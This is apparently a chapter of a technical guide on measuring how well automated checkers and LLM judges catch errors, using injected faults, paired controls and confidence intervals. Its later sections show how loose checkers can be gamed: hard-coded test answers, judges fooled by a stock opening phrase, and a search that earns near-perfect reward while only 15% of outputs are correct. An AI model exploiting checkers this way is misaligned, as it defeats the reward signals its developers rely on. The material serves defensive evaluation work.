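Software engineers have automated the use of recorded failures to inject similar ones. *IBIR* (Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2020) starts with the report of a bug that has since been fixed. The tool finds the lines of code whose wording best matches the report and applies common repairs to them in reverse. For instance, it deletes a statement where a repair would add one. It discards any altered program that does not compile. The idea also applies to text. If editors keep correcting "million" to "billion" in a model's financial summaries, a tester can take correct summaries and change "billion" back to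 "million".

Experts can also write the errors by hand, usually modelling them on bugs from a project's history. *A Declarative Framework for Hand-Crafted Mutation Analysis and Management* (Keles, 2026) describes a tool for organizing such errors. Testers can tag each error, for example as "easy" or "small", and run the tagged errors one at a time or turn on several at once. A tester with no record of past errors could start from a general list, such as the one in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which consists of incorrect calculations, incorrect premises, missing steps and irrelevant reasoning.

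Within each family, the tester varies the size of the error, its position and the number of errors in one output. Size can determine whether an error is caught. The cascade in Xin's audit, for example, missed off-by-one errors only when the numbers were large. Position affects how many later results change. An error in step 1 of the bus problem can change four later results, while an error in step 5 changes only the answer.

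Three error sizes, three positions, and either one or two errors make 18 combinations. With 20 items per combination and a control for every item, one family takes 720 calls to the checker. Varying one property at a time from a standard error takes only six combinations, or 240 calls, but it will miss interactions between properties, such as small errors that go unnoticed only when they come late.

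### Where the errors come from

A tester can write a script that makes the edits, ask a language model to write the errors, or keep wrong outputs that the upstream model produced by itself.

| Source | Certainty of the label | Realism | Cost | What may give the error away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted edit | High, if the script also updates whatever depends on the edit | Low, unless the edits copy recorded failures | Low once the script exists | Numbers or names that no longer agree |
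| Error written by a language model | Low until somebody checks it | Usually higher | Cheap to generate, expensive to check | Changes in tone, length or detail |
| Genuine wrong output | High for a wrong final answer, low for where it went wrong | Highest | Almost free to collect, expensive to label | No traces of editing, but many chance differences from any control |

Scripts work well for changing numbers, dates, units and names. They can record exactly what they changed, but they only produce errors that somebody thought of, and blind edits often don't resemble real errors. Khanfir and colleagues tried to imitate 157 real bugs by injecting 100 faults for each. They counted an injected fault as *coupled* to the real bug if it was caught only by tests that also caught the bug. Their tool produced a coupled fault for 36% of the bugs, while standard mutation testing did so for less than 1%.

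A language model can introduce errors that are not on a fixed list. According to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), mutants written by language models resemble real faults more closely than rule-based ones, but fewer of them compile and more of them repeat each other. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) sorts the unusable mutants into invalid ones, duplicates (identical to the original or to another mutant) and equivalents. The same categories apply to text, where an invalid output is one that fails the format checks.

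Genuine wrong outputs are realistic, at least for the model that wrote them, but they are hard to label. A wrong final answer shows that something went wrong, but not where or how many times. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared scripted errors with errors sampled from a model's own reasoning on multiplication and Sudoku. The researchers counted only the kinds of error that their program could recognise, such as a single wrong addition, and discarded every sample in which it found none. The labels could therefore miss other kinds of error, even in tasks this orderly.

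Genuine outputs may also be too badly broken to use. *EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) studied the automatic checks that decide whether an AI-written plugin for educational software is fit for release. Two models wrote 600 plugins, but only half could be parsed and none passed the basic functional tests, so they could not be used to measure the later checks. After some automatic repair, 112 plugins from an earlier batch of 540 passed the basic tests, but 107 of those had defects from more than one family. Kadir's models were small enough to run on rented hardware, and a stronger model would presumably produce more usable failures, but outputs with a single isolated mistake may still be rare.

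It is often practical to use both scripted edits and genuine failures. Testers control the exact size of a scripted error, so they can measure how detection changes with size. They can then use a smaller set of genuine failures to check whether the scripted edits cover the right families of error.

### A control edited to the same extent

An edit can change the style of a text as well as its content, so the control should be edited in the same way as the corrupted output. In the bus problem, the tester can apply the harmless rewording of step 2 to both versions, so that the control reads "Take away the 12 at home: 108 − 12 = 96" and the corrupted output differs only in having 98 instead of 96. When a language model writes the error, the same model should also rewrite the correct output, using the same prompt without the instruction to add a mistake. For a genuine wrong output, it is easier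 to make the control from the wrong output by correcting the mistake by hand and carrying the correction through to the end.

Rewrites meant to preserve a program's behaviour also need checking. *StaAgent* (2025) tests static analysers, which are programs that look for bugs in code without running it. It uses a language model to generate variants of a buggy program that should behave identically, bug included. Only 68.86% of the variants passed validation. Some did not compile, and in others the model had fixed the bug. Rewriting a correct program for use as a clean control could instead introduce a mistake.

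To check whether style alone reveals the errors, the tester can blank out the facts that the edit was meant to change and ask a person or another model to guess which member of each pair is corrupted. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the pairs differ in something besides the error. In the bus problem, the two texts are identical once the numbers are blanked out, so nobody can do better than chance. Pairs of essays will rarely be this hard to tell apart, and the tester may have to discard the most obvious ones.

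### Confirming the label

Changing 96 to 98 in a text does not guarantee that the result is wrong, so the tester needs to confirm separately that it is, by running it, recomputing it, or having a person who did not make the edit review it.

Kadir's rule for admitting an item is unusually explicit. The study uses eight families of defect, such as privacy, security and accessibility, and each family *f* has a construction check, written $H_f$, that returns 1 if the plugin has a defect of that family. A clean plugin *p* and its altered version *p′* enter the count only if

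$$H_f(p) = 0, \qquad H_f(p') = 1, \qquad H_g(p') = H_g(p) \ \text{ for every } g \ne f$$

An edit passes if the intended defect was absent before it and present after it, and nothing changed in the other seven families. Edits that fail go into a separate table so readers can see how many there were. For the bus problem, a few lines of code could apply the same rule by checking that step 2 was right before the edit and is wrong after it, and that every other step still follows from the one before.

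Kadir applied 40 kinds of edit to 120 clean plugins. All 4,800 combinations met the conditions, and the test used 1,440 of them, 12 for each clean plugin. The conventional checks (basic functional tests, security scans and dependency rules) detected 25.3% of these edited plugins. Adding checks written for the educational platform's own rules raised the detection rate to 100%, and neither set of checks rejected any of the clean plugins.

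The two perfect scores deserve some suspicion because, as Kadir points out, the construction checks and the checks under test come from the same specification, and some of them read the same field of the plugin. If an edit changes one field to switch on data collection without the user's consent, and both the confirmation and the checker read that field, they will always agree. The 100% therefore shows that the checks enforce the rules as written, but not that they would find a privacy problem that the specification describes badly. Confirmation is stronger evidence when it uses a different method from the checker, such as running the plugin and recording what it sends.

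*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents write test suites for whole applications. It contains an average of 74 faulty versions of each application. A coding agent makes each one by breaking a single requirement. To confirm the fault, the researchers run a reference test suite in which one particular test should fail. They drop the faulty version if that test passes, or if more than 20% of the other tests fail too, since a program that fails everywhere is easy to catch. At first, 32.4% of the faulty versions failed only the intended test. After an agent revised them and the researchers applied the filter, 73.0% did.

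Errors in ordinary prose usually need a human reviewer. The study of reasoning representations chose nine of 27 problems whose reasoning was correct throughout and produced 42 texts from them, each with an error. People checked that every text had exactly one intended error. For questions that depended on retrieved documents, the researchers used only two of their six text formats, because only those allowed a factual edit that left the retrieved documents unchanged.

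### What equivalent edits do to the result

Equivalent edits are common enough to distort a score. In mutation testing, studies put them at between 4% and 39% of all mutants, according to Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*. Suppose that a share *e* of the supposedly corrupted outputs is in fact correct, and that the checker rejects those at its ordinary false-alarm rate *F*. If *D* is its true detection rate, then

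$$\text{measured detection} = (1-e)\,D + e\,F$$

$$\text{measured net detection} = (1-e)\,(D-F)$$

A checker with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a net detection (the difference between the two) of 85 points. If a fifth of the corruptions are equivalent edits, which leave the output correct, the tester will measure a detection rate of 73% and a net detection of 68 points. If 39% of the corruptions were equivalent edits, a perfect checker would appear to miss more than a third of all errors.

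No program can remove all the equivalents, because whether two programs behave identically is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer for every pair. Detection tools can still help. Shu and colleagues tested 13 language models on 4,390 pairs of programs, and model-based methods beat all ten older ones on F1, a score that combines how many equivalents a method finds with how often the ones it flags are correct. Models that the researchers had trained further on labelled pairs did best. Models that only received a prompt did worse, and prompting is what most testers would try first. Several of the models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, are now old, and current ones may do better.

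When a language model filters the corrupted outputs, it discards those it classifies as correct, including any whose errors are too subtle for it to detect. A judge with similar weaknesses would then score too well, because the test would be missing its hardest items. So a person should check a sample of the discarded outputs as well as the kept ones.

### Leftover evidence and second errors

An edit meant to corrupt an output can leave it acceptable. If a solution gives its answer of $600 in a sentence and again in a box at the end, changing only the sentence to $800 leaves the correct answer in the box, and a checker that reads the box is right to accept it. Similarly, if an agent sent an email twice and the tester deletes only one copy from the log, the log still shows that the email was sent. Sanayei and colleagues exclude such cases when they build the tests for SAURON. Before editing,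 the tester should search the output for every place that states the fact being changed.

The opposite problem is an edit that introduces more than one error. Suppose a checker catches any one error 60% of the time, and catches different errors independently. It will reject 84% of outputs that contain two errors, because 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. A tester who believes that each of these outputs has one error will think the checker catches 84% of single errors instead of 60%. The accidental error may also be easier to catch than the intended one, which makes a family of subtle errors appear easy to detect. Two errors can even cancel out. If step 2 gives 98 and step 3 then computes 98 + 9 as 105, both steps are wrong but the final answer is still the correct $600.

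Deliberately combining errors in one output is useful, since real failures often have several causes. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, has a separate "hard" subset in which each reasoning chain contains two or three kinds of error. It avoids combining errors that alter the same step. A language model merges the errors into one chain, because pasting them together could let one change remove the context that another depends on. Separating these items from the single-error ones keeps the results for each error family interpretable.

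### When the expected verdict is wrong

When a checker's verdict differs from the expected one, the checker may not be at fault. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The paper's system tests agents in software that changes while they work. For instance, a clinic's location may change after an agent has read it but before the agent finishes booking an appointment there. A checker then examines the database and the agent's final report to decide whether the booking is right.

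To test this checker, the researchers prepared ten cases, five corrupted and five valid, and sealed the expected results before running each case once. Eight cases gave the expected result. In one of the two misses, the tester had changed the booking in the database to the clinic's old location. The expected result listed only one violation, the wrong booking, but the checker also flagged a mismatch between the agent's report and the booking. Both violations were real, so the expected result was incomplete. The other miss was a valid case that never reached the checker, because the test harness misread the curly brackets in some JSON and stopped with an error.

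So the checker rejected all five corrupted outputs and accepted all four valid ones that it received. Kadu and colleagues still report eight out of ten, and they did not repair the harness and rerun the case, since the repaired case would no longer have been held out. That seems right, because a tester who corrects the expectations after seeing the verdicts will tend to correct only those that make the checker look bad. It is safer to publish the original count alongside an explanation of each mismatch. They also admit that the test was sealed but not blind, because the file of cases had been read before the run. In any event, ten cases are too few to estimate the checker's error rate well.

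### Who writes the test

Language models often write the errors, and the checker may be a model from the same family. This can make the checker seem less or more accurate than it is. Sanayei and colleagues note that model judges can favour their own outputs, which would make a checker too lenient towards errors in its family's prose. Or the model writing the errors may include only those it can detect, leaving out the ones that both models would miss.

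Because agents running on Claude had built much of their system, Kadu and colleagues asked models from other companies for further tests. GPT-6 received excerpts from the rules and a description of the data, but no code, and specified 56 cases. The researchers implemented these, and a second GPT-6 chat reviewed whether each implementation matched its specification, after which 36 cases remained. The system accepted all ten valid cases, caught 24 of the 26 corrupted ones, and gave no verdict on the other two.

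A Gemini agent then designed another 56 cases and wrote the program that generated them. The system caught 25 of the 39 corrupted cases, accepted 12 of them as clean, and rejected three of 16 valid cases. The drop in the share of corrupted cases caught, from 92% to 64%, might mean that an outsider found weaknesses the earlier tests had missed. But the researchers dispute 19 of the Gemini agent's expected verdicts, so some of the drop may come from bad labels. A test writer who doesn't know the system is less likely to share its blind spots but more likely to misunderstand its rules, so someone has to settle the disputed verdicts before the 64% can be relied on.

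A model doesn't always outperform others on a test it wrote. Egashira and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to build their benchmark, but test suites written by that model caught only 37.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. Claude's suites were several times larger, so the comparison could hide a modest advantage for GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure such an advantage directly, a tester can have two model families write errors for the same clean outputs, run judges from both families on all the errors, and report results separately for each of the four pairings of writer and judge.

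## Measuring detection and false alarms

Once the tester has confirmed the labels, the checker judges every corrupted output and every clean control, and the tester counts the rejections. Counting is easy, but working out how far the counts apply to outputs outside the test is harder.

### Two rates and their difference

If a checker rejects *x* of *n* corrupted outputs and *y* of their *n* clean controls, then

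$$D = \frac{x}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{y}{n}, \qquad \text{net detection} = D - F$$

A checker that rejects everything has *D* = *F* = 1, so its net detection is 0. A checker that rejects 30% of outputs at random has *D* = *F* = 0.3, so its net detection is also 0. The lowest possible value is −1, for a checker that accepts every wrong output and rejects every right one.

These zeros depend on the two correct verdicts in each pair being opposite. They are opposite in 12 of the 13 error families that Sanayei and colleagues used. In the other family, an outside service fails, but the criterion requires only that the agent tried to use it, so the correct verdict is MET with or without the failure. A judge that always answers MET scores 1 in that family and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.08. Two judges in their comparison, Archipelago and Gandalf, averaged 0.08 and 0.09 in their default settings,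 about the same as always answering MET.

### Net detection as a difference in reward

Suppose a checker pays a reward of 1 for each output it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. A correct output earns 1 − *F* on average and a wrong one earns 1 − *D*. The gap is

$$(1 - F) - (1 - D) = D - F = 1 - \underbrace{(1 - D)}_{\text{wrong acceptances}} - \underbrace{F}_{\text{wrong rejections}}$$

So net detection is also the amount by which the checker pays more for being right than for being wrong. Gupta and Joshi use the same quantity under its name in statistics, the Youden index. Write *c* = 1 for a correct output and *c* = 0 for a wrong one, and the expected reward is

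$$E[\text{reward} \mid c] = (1 - D) + (D - F)\,c$$

Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes the constant 1 − *D* and leaves a signal proportional to *D* − *F*. It then divides by the standard deviation, which scales the signal by a further factor.

The formula assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the output is correct. A judge that accepts any answer opening with a certain phrase violates this assumption, and a model that learns to open with that phrase can earn far more than 1 − *D* for wrong answers. The formula also applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, so reward models that return scores need other measures.

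### A test with 200 pairs

Suppose a judge rejects 168 of 200 corrupted outputs and 26 of their 200 controls. Then *D* = 0.84, *F* = 0.13 and net detection is 0.71. Sanayei and colleagues measured these same rates on 637 pairs for Autorubric, a language-model judge, when they gave it the agent's full log.

The pairs carry more information than the two totals. They might divide like this:

| | Control accepted | Control rejected |
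|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted output rejected** | 144 | 24 |
| **Corrupted output accepted** | 30 | 2 |

The judge rejected both versions in 24 pairs, so those detections are not evidence that it noticed the error. Net detection comes from the pairs where the verdicts differ: (144 − 2) / 200 = 0.71.

Another 200 pairs would give somewhat different counts, so each rate needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, uses as the standard method. For an observed rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

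$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives about 0.78 to 0.88 for *D* and 0.09 to 0.18 for *F*. For net detection, let *b* be the 144 pairs in which the judge rejected only the corrupted output and *c* the 2 in which it rejected only the control. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.034$$

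and the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.78.

If the tester had required a detection rate of at least 0.80, this result would neither meet nor fail the requirement, because the interval contains 0.80. Bhardwaj's framework returns "inconclusive" in such cases. That seems better than reporting a pass that might be reversed after testing the next 200 pairs.

### How many rejections are right

In the test, 168 of the judge's 194 rejections were right, or 87%. That figure will not hold in use, because half of the test outputs were wrong by design. Suppose that 5% of real outputs are wrong and that *D* and *F* stay the same. Out of 10,000 outputs:

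| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 420 | 1,235 | 1,655 | 25% |
| Accepted | 80 | 8,265 | 8,345 | 1% |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |

Only a quarter of the rejected outputs are really wrong. In general, if a share *π* of outputs is wrong,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The checker is still useful as a filter, since it cuts the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 1%, but it also discards 13% of the correct ones. A developer who sends the rejected outputs to human reviewers should expect them to find nothing wrong with three out of four.

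Benchmarks need the calculation in reverse, because there the tester sees the share of outputs rejected, *R*, and wants the share that is wrong. Solving *R* = *πD* + (1 − *π*)*F* gives

$$\pi = \frac{R - F}{D - F}$$

With *R* = 0.1655, this returns the correct value, 0.05. But when errors are rare, the correction is sensitive to *F*. If *F* were really 0.09, the bottom of its interval, the formula would put the share of wrong outputs at 10%. If *F* were 0.18, the estimate would be negative. Two hundred controls are far too few to measure an error rate of 5% this way.

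### Perfect scores on small samples

Sanayei and colleagues tested 49 pairs per family. Their judge SAURON scored 1.00 in the family where a tool reports saving something it never saved, which means it detected all 49 cases and raised no false alarms.

The textbook interval, *p* ± 1.96 standard errors, is no help here, because it has a width of zero when *p* = 1. A better way is to ask how high the true miss rate *m* could be before a perfect score became surprising. A checker with miss rate *m* catches all 49 errors with probability (1 − *m*)<sup>49</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

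$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/49} \approx 0.06$$

A verifier with a perfect score on 49 items could still miss up to about 6% of errors of the kind tested. Dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same limit. To lower this limit to 1%, the tester would need 299 detections without a miss.

Differences between families can also be noise. If a checker had a 3% chance of missing each error in all 13 families, each family would have a 22% chance of a perfect score, and about three would get one by chance.

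Detecting a change in a checker takes larger samples than most people expect. Bhardwaj gives a figure of about 100 trials for detecting a 10-point drop in a pass rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. That figure applies when the starting rate is about 90% and known exactly. If the starting rate is an estimate, as it normally is, each version of the checker needs about 200 trials. Adding items until the result looks good invalidates the confidence interval. A sequential test lets the tester stop early under a rule fixed in advance. In Bhardwaj's experiments on agents, it reduced the number of trials by 78%.

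### Weighting the families

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have long used fault injection to estimate detection rates, which they call *coverage*. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) estimate coverage as the share of *n* independent injections that the system handles. They recommend drawing the faults at random from the mix expected in operation to keep bias low.

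Testers of AI checkers seldom do this. They usually make the same number of corrupted outputs in every family, and then have to put the real mix back with weights:

$$D = \sum_f w_f D_f$$

Here *w<sub>f</sub>* is the share of real errors that belong to family *f*. If a checker catches 95% of arithmetic errors and 40% of citation errors, and 80% of the errors in use are arithmetic errors and 20% are citation errors, then *D* = 0.84. The plain average of the two rates is 0.675. Sanayei and colleagues report the plain average over their families, which is reasonable for comparing judges but doesn't estimate what share of errors any of them would catch in use.

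A checker's overall detection rate is the average of its rates on each type of output, weighted by that type's share of the errors rather than its share of the traffic. If half of 10,000 outputs are sums and half are citations, and 8% of the sums and 2% of the citations are wrong, there are 400 wrong sums and 100 wrong citations. A checker that catches 95% of the wrong sums and 40% of the wrong citations catches 380 + 40 = 420 of the 500 errors, or 84%. Weighting the two rates by traffic gives only 67.5%. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, analyse this mistake in a model of a program watched by a checker. The size of the mistake depends on the covariance between how often the program fails on an input and how well the checker catches those failures. The covariance can be positive or negative, so the traffic-weighted figure isn't a safe lower bound.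 The overall false-alarm rate needs different weights, each type's share of the *correct* outputs, which here are 4,600 sums and 4,900 citations.

Popov and Strigini also show that a detection rate depends on the mix of errors the checker receives as well as on the checker itself. If developers retrain the upstream model and the wrong sums fall from 400 to 100, the checker's *D* drops from 0.84 to 0.675 even though the checker is unchanged and the number of errors it misses falls from 80 to 65. In principle, a new mix of errors can move the rate anywhere between 0 and 1, though Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely.

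Percentages misled hardware researchers in the same way. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, studied programs hit by random bit flips in memory. When they added four instructions that do nothing to the start of a small program, its coverage, the percentage of flips that cause no failure, rose from 62.5% to 75%. The instructions had only added running time during which a flip was harmless. In a real program, a protection scheme raised coverage from 87% to 99%, but the protected version ran so much longer that failures increased more than fivefold. They conclude that researchers should compare absolute numbers of failures.

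A tester can similarly inflate a checker's detection rate by adding easy errors. If the tester adds 200 garbled answers to the 200 corrupted outputs and the judge rejects every garbled answer, its detection rate rises from 84% to 92%. Giving each family of errors a fixed weight prevents this, provided that garbled answers are a separate family with a realistic weight.

Weighting changes the interval as well. With *n<sub>f</sub>* items in each family, sampled separately,

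$$\text{SE}^2 = \sum_f w_f^2\,\frac{D_f(1-D_f)}{n_f}$$

With 100 items in each of the two families, the standard error is 0.020, compared with 0.026 for 200 errors drawn at random from the mix. This approximation gets worse as detection approaches 100%. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) addresses that case, and *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) derives confidence limits that don't rely on the approximation. Neither the standard error nor these limits account for mistakes in the weights. If the real shares were 70% and 30%, *D* would be 0.785, a shift larger than the standard error.

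### Repeated runs and related items

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose it always catches 140 of the 200 errors, never catches 20, and catches the remaining 40 in 70% of runs. Its detection rate is still 0.84, but the uncertainty now has two parts, one from the choice of errors and one from the judge's randomness. With *k* runs per error,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right)$$

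In this example the two variances are 0.092 and 0.042. One run per error gives a standard error of 0.026, and five runs per error reduce it to 0.022. Using the same 1,000 calls on 1,000 different errors would reduce it to 0.012. Repeated runs are useful mainly for identifying the 40 errors on which the verdict changes from run to run.

A standard error of 0.012 is wrong for 1,000 verdicts on 200 errors because it treats them as 1,000 independent results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

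The tester should also run the checker the way the finished system will. If the system takes the majority of three verdicts, it catches the 40 uncertain errors 78% of the time instead of 70%, and *D* rises only to 0.86. Using different models as the three judges may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones.

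Items made from one source cause the same trouble as repeated runs. If a tester makes eight corrupted versions of each of 25 solutions, a judge that misunderstands one problem may get all eight wrong. With *m* items per source and a correlation *ρ* between their results, the number of independent items is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 for checker failures among eight responses to the same prompt, and note that the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. Whatever its cause, a correlation of 0.53 reduces the effective sample size from 200 items to about 42 and widens the interval for *D* from 0.78–0.88 to roughly 0.70–0.92.

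*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling. With the 25 solutions, a tester would draw 25 at random, allowing repeats, take all the items belonging to each, and recompute net detection. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The paper also runs a null test, comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Someone testing a checker can do the same by replacing the corrupted outputs with a second set of clean ones. If net detection then differs clearly from zero, something in the test other than the errors is affecting the verdicts.

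### Comparing two checkers

Suppose judge A catches 168 of the 200 errors and judge B catches 156, a difference of 6 percentage points. Both judges saw the same errors, so the results can be paired. Suppose both caught 150, only A caught 18, only B caught 6, and neither caught 26. Only the 24 errors that one judge caught and the other missed help show which judge is better. In 24 flips, a fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 about 2% of the time. The paired 95% interval for the difference is 6 ± 5 points, which excludes zero. Treating the results as two separate samples would widen the interval to about 6 ± 8 points, and the difference would look as if it could easily be chance.

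Repeated runs are worthwhile in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels most of the variation that comes from some errors being harder than others, and much of what remains is randomness in the verdicts, which averaging reduces. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per question and 3.5 standard errors after the predictions were averaged over five successive training checkpoints.

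A may detect more wrong outputs than B because it is stricter, not because it is a better judge. Suppose A rejects 26 of the controls and B only 14. Both then have a net detection of 0.71. If 5% of 10,000 real outputs are wrong, A catches 30 more wrong outputs than B but also rejects 570 more good ones. That may be acceptable in a filter on medical advice but not in one on film recommendations. Net detection can't show which is better for a given use, because it gives the two rates equal weight however serious each kind of mistake is. A tester should therefore always publish *D* and *F* along with the difference.

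### Outputs the checker could not read

The comparison can turn on how the tester counts outputs that got no verdict. Ray's two maths checkers, described earlier, raised no false alarms, but their detection rates on the 60 wrong answers depend on the rule:

| Unread wrong answers count as | math-verify | SymPy checker |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 50 of 60 (83%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Left out | 40 of 50 (80%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |
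| Missed | 40 of 60 (67%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

The last rule reverses the ranking. Classical fault injection has precedents for both excluding results and counting them as misses. Arlat and colleagues excluded faults that never became active, because these never tested the mechanism. But when the observation period ended without a response, they counted the fault as not covered, which makes their estimate pessimistic.

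Sanayei and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error on both faulty outputs and clean controls, so it lowers *D* and raises *F*. This prevents a judge from improving its score by not answering, but it also means that a judge that never answers gets *D* = 0, *F* = 1 and a net detection of −1, the same as one that gets every case wrong. Autorubric scored −0.94 on cases where the agent's report disagreed with the stored data. Sanayei and colleagues interpret negative scores as a sign that a judge flags clean controls more often than faulty outputs. But Autorubric could not access the stored data, and it may have returned no verdict. Either problem could produce this score, and they need different fixes.

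Gupta and Joshi want every study of a checker to report the rate of invalid responses. In a paired test, the tester should report this rate separately for corrupted outputs and controls. If the checker fails to parse 20% of the corrupted outputs but only 2% of the controls, the edits have probably damaged the format, and some of the apparent detections are parsing failures.

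## Testing answer checkers, schema validators and unit tests

Checkers that are ordinary programs are the easiest kind to test. They usually return the same verdict every time, they take very little compute to run, and when one accepts a wrong output, the tester can read its code to see why. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, the source of the earlier figures on math-verify and jsonschema, Ray also built and tested three such checkers: one for maths answers, one for tool calls, and one that runs unit tests on short Python functions.

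### Loose and strict checkers on the same outputs

For each kind, Ray wrote a loose checker with deliberate bugs and a strict one without them, and ran both on the same outputs. The bugs are the sort that a programmer in a hurry might leave in:

- The maths checker takes the first number it finds as the answer. If the key is 42, it accepts "42 is too high, so the answer is 40". It also overlooks contradictory final answers and tolerates too large a numerical error.
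- The tool-call validator looks only for the required fields, ignoring the tool's name and the fields' values. It lets extra fields through, pulls JSON out of surrounding prose, and silently keeps one value when a field appears twice.
- The code checker runs only a few visible tests, so a program that hard-codes their answers passes. It also accepts a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it, and it has no proper time limit.

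The tasks were small, such as simple arithmetic, scheduling an event or reversing a string, and the outputs came from templates. Ray ran the test with ten random seeds, each drawing a different sample from a larger pool.

| | Outputs per run | Wrong outputs | Loose checker accepted | Strict checker accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 200 | 120 | 83.2% of wrong | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 500 | 86.9% of wrong | 0% |
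| Programs | 100 | 100 | 55.7% of wrong | 0% |

The tool-call and code sets contain no correct outputs, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. A validator that rejected everything would have matched the strict one. The maths set does include 80 correct answers. In an average run, the loose checker accepted about 100 wrong answers, and Ray also reports that the strict checker rejected about 100 of all the answers, right or wrong, that the loose one accepted. The strict checker therefore rejected few, if any, of the correct answers that the loose one accepted.

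The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Ray chose the errors, labelled the outputs and wrote the strict checkers, so all three reflect Ray's idea of a correct output. Ray acknowledges that the strict checker is a proxy for correctness, not a proof. Kadir's perfect scores on educational plugins had the same weakness.

A separate test did include correct programs. It used 20 programs, 4 correct and 16 wrong, written for four tasks in the style of the HumanEval benchmark. The loose checker accepted all 20 and the strict one accepted only the correct ones, so their net detections were 0 and 1. But with only four correct programs, a checker that wrongly rejects as many as 53% of correct programs would still accept all four about one time in twenty.

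### Which check removed which errors

Ray then turned each loose checker into the strict one by adding one check at a time.

| Checker | Check added | Wrong outputs still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (120 wrong) | None | 100 |
| | Require a marked final answer | 28 |
| | Reject contradictory final answers | 28 |
| | Tighten the numerical tolerance | 0 |
| Tool calls (500 wrong) | None | 437 |
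| | Check the tool's name | 374 |
| | Check the argument values | 187 |
| | Reject extra fields | 124 |
| | Reject repeated fields | 62 |
| | Require a JSON object and nothing else | 0 |
| Code (100 wrong) | None | 55 |
| | Require exact return values | 26 |
| | Add hidden tests | 0 |
| | Check the function's name | 0 |
| | Add a time limit | 0 |

The final-answer marker removed 72 of the 100 accepted maths errors, and checking argument values removed 187 of the 437 accepted tool-call errors. The sizes of these reductions partly reflect the mix of errors tested, so the table isn't a reliable ranking of the fixes. Ray lists eight kinds of tool-call error, and each step in that part of the table removed close to 62.5 errors (an eighth of 500) or three times that. The 87% acceptance rate therefore means roughly that seven of the eight kinds got through. If most errors in real tool calls were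 wrong tool names, checking the name would be the most useful step.

The last three tool-call checks also concern form more than content. They removed 187 accepted outputs that had already passed the checks on name and values. Some developers would accept a correct call with a sentence of prose around it.

A check may be useful even if adding it doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers accepted. The time limit didn't reduce that number, but without it an endless loop can stall the whole run. A check can also appear redundant because an earlier one has already caught the same errors, which it would have caught itself if it had been added first. To measure what each check contributes, a tester can start from the strict version, remove one check at a time, and count the wrong answers that get through.

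### How quickly a search finds the bugs

The loose checkers' bugs are easy to find by trial and error. Ray let a simple search submit outputs from a fixed pool of templates, with only the reward as feedback. In 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, the search needed at most two queries to find a wrong output that the checker accepted. It never needed more than four. Blind guessing would do about as well. If 87% of wrong tool calls pass, the chance that at least one of two random picks passes is 1 − 0.13² ≈ 98%.

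A longer search, which kept the highest-scoring templates and altered them, ended with an average reward of 0.97 on the maths task, although the strict checker would have accepted only 15% of the outputs. For tool calls, the average reward was 1.00 and the strict checker would again have accepted 15%. When the strict checker supplied the reward, the gap between reward and correctness was necessarily zero, because Ray measured correctness with that same checker. These searches over templates don't show how a trained language model responds to a faulty checker.

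### Existing validators

In all ten wrong maths answers that math-verify accepted, the right value appears somewhere in the prose, but the response never marks a final answer. The library accepted every output of this type. If unmarked answers are allowed, it arguably made no mistakes. A developer who requires a marked answer should check for one before calling the library.

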